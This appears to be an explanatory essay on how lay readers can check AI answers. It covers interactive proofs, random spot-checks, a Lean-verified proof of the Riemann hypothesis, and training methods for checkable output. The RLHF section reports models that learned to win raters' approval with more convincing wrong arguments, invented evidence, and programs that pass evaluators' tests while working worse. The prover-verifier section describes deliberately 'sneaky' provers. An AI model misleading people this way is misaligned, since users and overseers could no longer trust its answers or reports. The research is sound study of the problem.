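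A reader can use a model's published accuracy record to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. If a model answers 90.5% of questions about Colombian law correctly, the odds that its answer to a similar question is correct are about 9.5 to 1 before any further check. The record can't show which answers are wrong, and it may not carry over to another subject or kind of question. The accuracy of the models Hossain and colleagues tested fell from about 92% to about 71% when the material changed. Bean and colleagues' medical experiment suggests that a record based on complete, well-written questions may also overstate a chatbot's accuracy on a patient's vague description.

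*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, also treats demonstrated competence as only part of what justifies trust in an AI system. It calls for claims that are open to refutation, intellectually honest behaviour, and technical systems that record where information came from. Such a record would help a reader find out whether two chatbots had used the same web page, in which case their agreement would add little evidence that the answer was right.

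A human specialist can ask about things the reader didn't know were relevant, examine a patient or read the whole contract. This gives the specialist evidence that neither chatbot had, which is the kind of separate route Goldman has in mind. Human judgements in general may also vary more than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research in which the figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Neither figure compares people with models, so the paper doesn't show how often a doctor and a chatbot make the same mistake.

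People can also hold a specialist responsible for bad advice. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, discusses the view that trust, as opposed to reliance, is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. An AI system can't answer for its actions, although the company behind it might. Accountability gives a specialist a reason to be careful and gives the client someone to turn to if the advice is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the advice is right.

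Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that experts have much the same biases. This is a reason to be wary of an expert's confident forecast, but much less reason to doubt a pharmacist who looks up whether two medicines interact.

A specialist may also have consulted a chatbot. If a doctor simply repeats its answer, the patient has heard the same opinion twice. The patient can check for this by asking how the doctor reached the conclusion and what would have changed it.

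## Can a claim be checked without being understood?

A person who can't follow the argument for a claim can sometimes still test the claim. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend will be right every time. If the pens are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

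After ten correct answers, the man has strong evidence that his friend can tell the pens apart, although he still can't see any difference. He hasn't quite confirmed that the pens differ in colour, because his friend could have told them apart by a scratch on one of them.

### A powerful prover and a limited verifier

Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define it as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who has limited time but can make random choices. It needs two properties:

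- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover will very probably get the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier will very probably not accept it, whatever the prover says.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than a good score in an experiment. An experiment measures how often readers accept the wrong answers they happen to see, while soundness has to hold for the most misleading answer anyone could devise. When the verifier is a computer program, the chance of accepting a false claim can be tiny. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes six families of tasks for AI agents in which it is below 1 in 8 million.

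People are less reliable than programs. Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to a person questioning a chatbot, and allow for the person making mistakes. Other researchers use a prover and a weaker verifier to train models, but they take the model as it is. Like Fok and Weld, they care about whether an explanation helps someone verify the answer. Their review works as follows:

1. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed throughout.
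2. The person chooses a check, the chatbot supplies the details it requires, and the person carries it out.
3. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows.
4. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if the permitted number of rounds runs out first.

Rejection therefore means only that the claim did not pass, which is different from showing that it is false.

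The amount of evidence depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ, the person accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5%.

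This works because the evidence for a false claim doesn't grow on average. Each check on a false claim either multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or reduces it to zero. The average therefore never rises above 1. Because the evidence is also never negative, it can reach 20 in at most one review out of 20. This limit holds even if the chatbot adapts its replies to everything the person has asked.

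The other guarantee is that a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, if for each check the chatbot answers adequately with probability at least a and the person then carries out the check correctly with probability at least c. Both this bound and the limit on false acceptance, q̄ⁿ, shrink as n grows, because more checks catch more false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake.

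### Reviewing a schedule

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a conference schedule that a chatbot says has no conflicts. The organiser turns that claim into requirements. Every session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can find the conflict by comparing those two entries, regardless of how the chatbot defends the schedule.

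The organiser has to write the list before questioning the chatbot, randomly choose which requirements to check, and compare the entries with the original records. If the chatbot chose the requirements, it could steer the organiser away from Lee.

Suppose a wrong schedule breaks 20% of its requirements. A check of one random requirement has an 80% chance of finding no fault, and the chance that 14 independent checks all find none is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. An organiser who wants that chance below 5% can stop after 14 checks, however long the list of requirements is.

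That assumes the organiser never makes a mistake. If each check on a sound schedule has a 2% chance of failing because the chatbot cites the wrong record or the organiser misreads a time, the schedule passes all 14 checks only 75% of the time. The same error rate raises the chance of accepting a wrong schedule only slightly, from 4.4% to at most 4.7%.

| Checks required | Wrong schedule accepted (at most) | Sound schedule accepted (at least) |
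|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 81.7% |
| 14 | 4.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 66.8% |

An organiser who wants to accept at most 5% of wrong schedules and at least 80% of sound ones can't guarantee both, because the first target requires at least 14 checks and the second allows at most 11. If each check were done correctly 99% of the time, any number from 14 to 22 would meet both targets. Showing the two records side by side may therefore help more than adding checks.

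Most organisers would look again at an apparent conflict before throwing out the schedule. If they repeat each failed check once, and their second reading is as reliable as the first and independent of it, then with 15 checks they would accept over 99% of sound schedules and about 4% of wrong ones. Repeating a check corrects a slip of attention, but it won't help an organiser who has misunderstood how the records show time zones.

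The assumption that 20% of the requirements are broken matters even more. If a schedule breaks only one of 20 requirements, a random draw misses the fault 95% of the time, and the organiser needs 59 draws to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 would be far less work. Even if the draws never repeat a requirement, 19 checks have a 5% chance of missing the fault, so the organiser would still have to check all 20 to get below 5%.

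The organiser doesn't know how many requirements the chatbot has broken, so a guarantee of finding a fault has to hold even if there is only one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, and that someone who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random draws. If only a fifth of the checks were random and the rest followed up suspicions, the total would rise to 1,663 checks. Following up suspicions may well find faults faster, but its chance of exposing one is unknown.

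For a real conference, a short program could compare all the times at once. Random checks make more sense when each check takes a lot of effort, as a phone call to a speaker does, and when a bad answer probably contains many faults.

### When the verifier lacks the knowledge

Zhang and colleagues report simulations that used language models instead of people. One model defended its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question, while a second challenged the answer and decided whether to accept it. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

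| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

Haiku told right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the first set of questions but not at all on the second. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of most of these simulations, says such failures happen because the verifier doesn't know enough to judge the replies.

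The verifying models chose their own questions, and the probability that those questions would expose a false claim was unknown, so the results don't test the mathematical guarantees. They do suggest what happens when someone questions a chatbot without a reliable way to check its answers. A patient who asks challenging questions about a diagnosis may, like Haiku on the harder exam, be able to keep the conversation going but unable to judge the replies.

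### Which claims have cheap checks?

Some results take far less work to check than to produce, such as the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a chatbot gives the last number as 51.

A user can test this without redoing the multiplication by picking a random column of 0s and 1s, say (0, 1). Multiplying B by this column gives (6, 8), and multiplying A by that result gives (22, 50). Multiplying the chatbot's answer by the same column gives (22, 51), so the answer is wrong. With the column (1, 0), the user would have missed the error, because both calculations give (19, 43).

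This test, which Freivalds published in 1977, catches any wrong product at least half the time, so running it five times leaves at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing an error. Multiplying two grids with 1,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 2 billion arithmetic steps, while running the test five times takes about 30 million.

A test that takes a computer little work may still be hard for a person. Zhang and colleagues compare small tests with a full multiplication for someone with a fixed amount of effort. They find that five small tests meet a 5% limit on false acceptance, while a full multiplication narrowly misses it. This result depends on their assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it meets the limit too.

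Other technical claims differ greatly in what a lay user can check:

| Claim | Available check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule has no conflicts | Compare entries with the records | Whether the records are right |
| The matrix product is correct | Multiply by random 0s and 1s | Whether these were the right matrices |
| The program works | Run it on cases with known results | Cases that nobody tried |
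| The theorem is true | Run a formal proof through a proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people think |
| The literature summary is fair | Compare sampled sentences with their sources | What the summary left out |
| The diagnosis is right | Compare it with the symptoms | Other illnesses with the same symptoms |

Readers can only partly check a literature summary. If a fifth of its sentences lack support, 14 randomly chosen sentences will probably include at least one of them, and a reader who can follow the sources may catch it. But nobody can randomly sample the studies that the summary should have mentioned unless someone has already listed them, so omissions can go unnoticed however many sentences a reader checks.

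A diagnosis is even harder for a patient to check. A wrong one can fit every symptom the patient knows about, and the patient cannot estimate how often that happens. A laboratory test may have a known error rate, but the patient needs a professional to choose it and interpret the result. Waiting to see whether the treatment works is slow and sometimes dangerous.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

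On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The problem dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from certain well-understood exceptions.

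Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, but no ordinary paper explaining the argument. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, that is too much code for any human to digest.

Mathematicians had already faced smaller versions of this problem. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check the proof by computer. A team led by Johan Commelin later verified a proof for the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

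Lean has a large part that translates the author's shorthand into a minimal logical language, and a small part, called the kernel, that checks every step in that language against fixed rules. Only the kernel has to be right for the result to be trustworthy, however the author or an AI system came up with the steps. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business. Unlike the organiser checking a schedule, the kernel checks every step, so it can't miss a bad one by chance.

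A week before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone has "verified in Lean". Xataka applies them to this one:

- Is the formal statement the right one? The proof uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that Alpöge did not write.
- Does the code compile? All 175,187 files do. Dozens of people compiled them, and an isolated rebuild at MIT produced an identical proof file.
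- Does it prove exactly that statement? A separate comparison tool confirmed that it does.
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Several independently written kernels accepted the proof, which assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Checking a proof with separately written kernels matters because Lean has had bugs. These kernels are unlikely to share a bug, so their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between two chatbots trained on similar text. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

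This shows that the hypothesis is true, but not why. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human yet understood it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge himself did not yet understand all the arguments, and researchers had begun looking for shorter explanations.

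Hardwig thought a chain of authority had to end with someone who has the evidence. Here the chain ends with a computation that anyone with enough computing power can repeat, and with the people who vouch for the statement.

### What the formal statement means

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros of the zeta function with real part greater than 1. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A headline saying that Lean had verified the Riemann hypothesis would then be false, even though every step of the proof was valid.

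*Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the same point about Fermat's Last Theorem. A person only has to check that the Lean statement expresses the informal theorem, which is far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument. But a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, because it gives people unjustified confidence.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to trust. A contributor had added it to Mathlib "just for fun" before the proof existed, so they had no reason to make it easier for Alpöge to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind the statement.

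The statement can be relied on only if the definitions it uses are right, including the definition of the zeta function. The same addition to Mathlib includes proofs that the function equals the usual infinite sum where that sum converges, and that it is smooth everywhere except at one point. Only one function has both properties, so these proofs confirm that the definition is right. A lay reader can't judge this, but many mathematicians can read a short definition, even though none can read 17 million lines.

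The public also hears many claims that no certificate covers. Mint repeated Alpöge's remark that the work had produced over 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said the page count was a joke. Someone might also read that the proof reveals the pattern of the primes and conclude that mathematicians can now predict each one. The hypothesis actually limits how far the number of primes can stray from mathematicians' estimates. Lean can't correct a misleading description of a theorem, so a lay reader needs a mathematician or a careful journalist for that.

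### Testing AI-written software by running it

People who can't program now ask chatbots for software, and they can check it by using it. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a program that calculates the tax and total on each invoice. She can't read the code, but she knows from experience what the tax and total should be, so she can compare the program's results with old invoices.

If she picks 59 old invoices at random and the program gets them all right, she can be fairly confident that it gets fewer than one in 20 such invoices wrong. A program that failed on one in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right, by the same calculation as for the schedule with one fault among 20 requirements. If she made up 59 simple invoices instead, she might never try a refund, a discount or a foreign customer.

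Even a proper random sample covers only the kind of invoices the shopkeeper already has. It can't show what the program does when the tax rate changes, and it may miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand invoices. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. The shopkeeper also can't tell from correct totals whether the program stores her customers' details safely, and an attacker will look for inputs she didn't think to try.

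Much heavier testing can find faults even in software with formal proofs. The kirancodes.me article *who watches the watchers* describes an experiment in which Claude tested a formally verified library for compressing files. Claude ran nearly 106 million automated tests over about 19 hours, feeding the library unusual or damaged data, and found one memory vulnerability and four inputs that caused crashes.

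Both faults were outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, because nobody had specified how that part should behave, according to the conclusion quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The other was in supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct. Buzzard's questions about Lean proofs are meant to catch the same two problems, a wrong or missing statement and a flaw in the underlying system.

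The shopkeeper can't run such tests or write a formal specification, but she can limit the harm an undetected fault would do. If she uses the program only on her own computer and looks over each invoice before sending it, a wrong total is a nuisance that she may catch. If she puts the program on a public website with her customers' payment details, the main danger is that someone steals those details. Her 59 correct invoices are almost no evidence that the details are safe, so she needs someone who can examine the code.

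## Can AI systems be trained to write answers that are easier to check?

The shopkeeper has to check whatever program the chatbot gives her. The chatbot's developer could train the model to write programs and answers that are easier to check. One obvious method is to reward the answers people approve of, but people sometimes approve of wrong ones.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss some errors, this training can raise ratings by making answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

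Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they call the first systematic study of the problem. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its judges were 35 freelancers, who had the passage and three minutes per question. Another model wrote programs. Its judges were ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes and could run the programs.

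| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time.

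Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. The wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program the model had written before training. A shopkeeper who tests a program on a few simple invoices could be misled in the same way.

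In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect in the passage task. During training, the model was given only the opening of each passage, usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model received none of it. When they supplied full passages in one experiment, accuracy rose along with the reward. They also switched to a different model and did not repeat the human tests, so they have not shown how people would have judged the corrected model's answers. They found milder problems in the programming task and doubted that these explained most of the effect there.

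The original team replied that real raters don't have time to check long passages either. This is true of many lay raters, although a careful company would train a model differently. A reward model without access to the passage can only reward arguments that sound right, and a lay person rating a dense technical answer is in much the same position. The laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* missed the differences in accuracy that physicians saw, and training a model on ratings like theirs would do little to make it more accurate.

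### A game with two provers and a verifier

A developer can reward correct answers instead, if the answers are known. Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. But rewarding only correctness can make the reasoning unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model this way on grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer and used several methods for each problem, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. This happened without a penalty on length, which can make a model's sentences terse.

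Kirchner and colleagues therefore also rewarded solutions that a much weaker model could check. They used a prover and a verifier, an idea borrowed from interactive proofs. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a small one built with about a thousandth of the computing power. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role.

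The training ran in rounds:

1. The researchers collected right and wrong solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They trained the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random for each problem.
3. They added the new solutions, including the successful deceptions, to the material for the next verifier, and started again with fresh copies of both models.

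A trick that worked in one round was therefore likely to fail in the next, and the sneaky prover had to find another.

The exact reward depended on how a solution compared with other attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for those attempts. If s was above zero, the reward was

+s if the solution suited the role, and −s if it did not.

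If s was zero or below, the reward was −1. A correct solution with s = 0.8 earned 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role. A correct solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average earned −1 even in the helpful role.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

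OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the deceptions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, but then gave 5 times 9 as 36. In the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. The arithmetic in that answer is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

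The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, the attacks generally took longer to succeed, and some never did within the time allowed. This evidence is weaker than the guarantee an interactive proof gives, because somebody might find an attack the researchers didn't try.

### What happened when people checked the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. Every contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

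OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained heavily for correctness alone as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original.

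In a smaller pilot, contractors also seemed to find the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

Several features of the experiment make it a poor guide to dense technical answers. All the problems were grade-school mathematics, which most adults can solve given time. The contractors were short of time, whereas a patient reading about hazard ratios may lack the knowledge to check the answer at all. The method also needs training problems with known answers. These are plentiful in arithmetic, but there is often no agreed answer to what a trial means for a particular patient. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but did not test this.

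### The legibility tax and the separate translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover kept about half of the improvement in performance. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax, where legibility means how easily a reader or a weaker model can follow and check an answer.

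A developer who accepts this loss of accuracy gives users answers that are easier to check but more often wrong. Whether users benefit depends on how many of the extra errors they catch, and if nobody reads the working, they just get more wrong answers.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could do badly at both solving problems and explaining the solutions, because the text it needs to solve a problem differs from the text a reader needs. Kim and Lee tested a way to separate the two jobs. They first trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers, so that the verifier had to improve.

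On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached 22.3%. They note that this version wrote its checkable solution without first writing out any working, which may explain part of the gap. The translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to check them.

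The solver's and translator's final answers matched 99.8% of the time because, during training, a program compared the two answers and the translator lost points if they differed. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer. This is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached that answer, because the translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument and still pass.

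A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator nearly always kept those wrong answers. Training penalized the translator for making wrong answers especially convincing, but in use wrong answers aren't labeled, so the reader still has to find them.

Comparing two numbers is easy, but most technical answers can't be reduced to a single number. Suppose a translator turned "cut the composite endpoint by 30%" into "prevents 30% of heart attacks". A program that compared only the figures would miss the error, because both are 30%. A developer would also have to check the population, outcome, time period and uncertainty, which models often drop when they summarise.

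Another possible check is to hide the end of an explanation and see whether other models reach the same conclusion from the rest. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this check as a training reward in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They cut a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, gave each shortened version to three other models, and rewarded the model whenever one of them reached the same answer.

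Training with this reward alone also lowered average accuracy, by 3.2 percentage points in one model and 2.2 in the other. Separate training on the final answers alone left both models slightly more accurate than they were originally. However, the method rewards agreement, and the other models may follow a mistaken argument to the same wrong answer. They were also about as capable as the model whose answers they read, so their success is little evidence that lay readers would succeed.

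### Training for readers outside mathematics

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, come closer to lay readers of technical text. They measure how much people learn from science news by asking the same questions before and after they read it:

gain = share correct afterwards − share correct before.

In the first study, 30 undergraduates in science and technology subjects read about 30 research topics, some as abstracts, some as news articles and some as social media posts. The students learned about as much from news articles as from abstracts, and less from posts.

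Asking people about every AI-written article would cost too much, so the researchers built a simulated reader from a language model and adjusted it to answer as the students had. They used it to pick the articles that should teach readers the most. In a second study with people, readers answered more questions correctly after reading these articles than after reading articles from a strong comparison method.

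This is evidence that a simulated reader can help produce clearer text outside mathematics. However, it concerns interpretation rather than checking, because the questions came from the papers' abstracts and a reader could score full marks on an article that faithfully repeated a false finding. The students also had more scientific training than many lay users.

A different approach is to train a model to give the probability that its answer is right. A reader can use this estimate without following the argument. Ordinary training for correctness discourages such estimates. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this training encourages a model to guess when uncertain, because a guess is sometimes right and a wrong answer carries no extra penalty.

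Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated probability of being right, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, or 0.2 on average. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.36 on average. No other stated probability gives a higher average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training made models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, while training with this reward made it a better guide.

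Well-calibrated confidence figures may still not help a reader choose which answers to check. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination, which here means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't show which answers are wrong. The training also requires known answers, as the prover-verifier game does.

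Explanations usually contain many claims of differing certainty, so a single confidence figure for the whole answer isn't enough. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) addresses this by rewarding a text according to how well a reader can estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a question after reading it. The reward is higher if the text leaves the reader confident of true things and unsure of doubtful ones, which is close to what a lay user needs. However, the reader during training was a small neural network. The researchers thought this sufficient because reading is "not a fundamentally hard task", but a lay person may find a dense technical answer hard to read.

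### Is a weaker model a good stand-in for a lay person?

Almost all of these methods use a model in place of a reader, because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. The best evidence that this substitution works comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who were surprised to find that solutions easier for the small verifier to judge were also easier for people to judge.

Their result also depended on the size of the verifier. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power behaved similarly. One with a ten-thousandth made the training unstable and the solutions poor, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to follow. The researchers may not have found the best settings for these two sizes. Still, a developer can't tell from a patient's education what size of verifier should represent them.

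In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 strong models but ranked 11th at helping the small models finish.

The researchers then asked small models to judge whether complete reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the small models judged better when the reasoning came from a strong model that had ranked high for helpfulness. In logic puzzles, they rejected such reasoning less often when it was correct but did not catch more of the errors. In graduate-level science, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues think the small models lacked the necessary facts, which clear steps could not supply. Lay users also lack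 facts they need to judge specialist answers, so training that works in mathematics may do little for them in medicine.

Weak models and lay people also fail in different ways. Soós and colleagues found that a model asked to answer as a reader was far too accurate to represent one and never chose "I do not know". Telling it to act like a student barely helped. Its answers came closer to human ones when it worked from a short summary of what a reader might remember, and especially when it assigned a probability to every option, including "I do not know". Even then, it answered more questions correctly before reading than the students did.

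A smaller model isn't necessarily more like a person. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models picked out with those that readers picked. More capable models agreed with readers more, up to the level of agreement between two readers. That level was low (0.040, compared with 0.093 for a typical pair of models), so a single simulated reader can't represent lay readers in general.

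A weaker model is therefore useful for checking steps that a person could check given time, such as arithmetic, but it is a poor substitute for a lay reader when the difficulty is missing knowledge, limited memory or not knowing what to doubt. Developers could adjust the weaker model to match real readers, as Soós and colleagues did, and then test the trained model on new readers. For medical or legal answers, that test would have to include convincing wrong answers and count how many the readers accept. None of these experiments ran such a test after training a model to be easier to check.

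## What should a standard for explanations require?

Before developers can test whether their models' answers help lay readers, they have to decide what a good answer contains. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies have written rules about explanations, but hardly any specify what a chatbot must include in an ordinary answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to filter job applications. Article 13 requires a company that supplies such a system to make it transparent enough for "deployers", such as those employers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also give them instructions that state how accurate the system is, which measures of accuracy it used, and which circumstances could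 affect the result.

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a hospital. A patient who asks a chatbot about a heart drug at home isn't a deployer. Most of the required information concerns the system as a whole. The instructions must describe any features that help explain its output, but Article 13 doesn't specify what an explanation of a single answer must contain.

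These duties have not yet begun. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These dates come from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of *Article 113*, which includes a July 2026 amendment. The Council of the EU (2026) says the duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

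Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They also have to mark AI-generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

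The Commission expects disclosure to help people adjust their trust. It may help someone who thinks they are talking to a nurse. But a person who has deliberately opened a chatbot learns nothing new from the disclosure, and it doesn't help them decide whether a particular sentence is right.

Another part of Article 50 comes closer to what lay readers need. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters such as health must label it, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor has taken responsibility for it. The Commission counts a review only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examined the substance, so correcting the spelling is not enough. However, the rule does not cover a private reply to one user.

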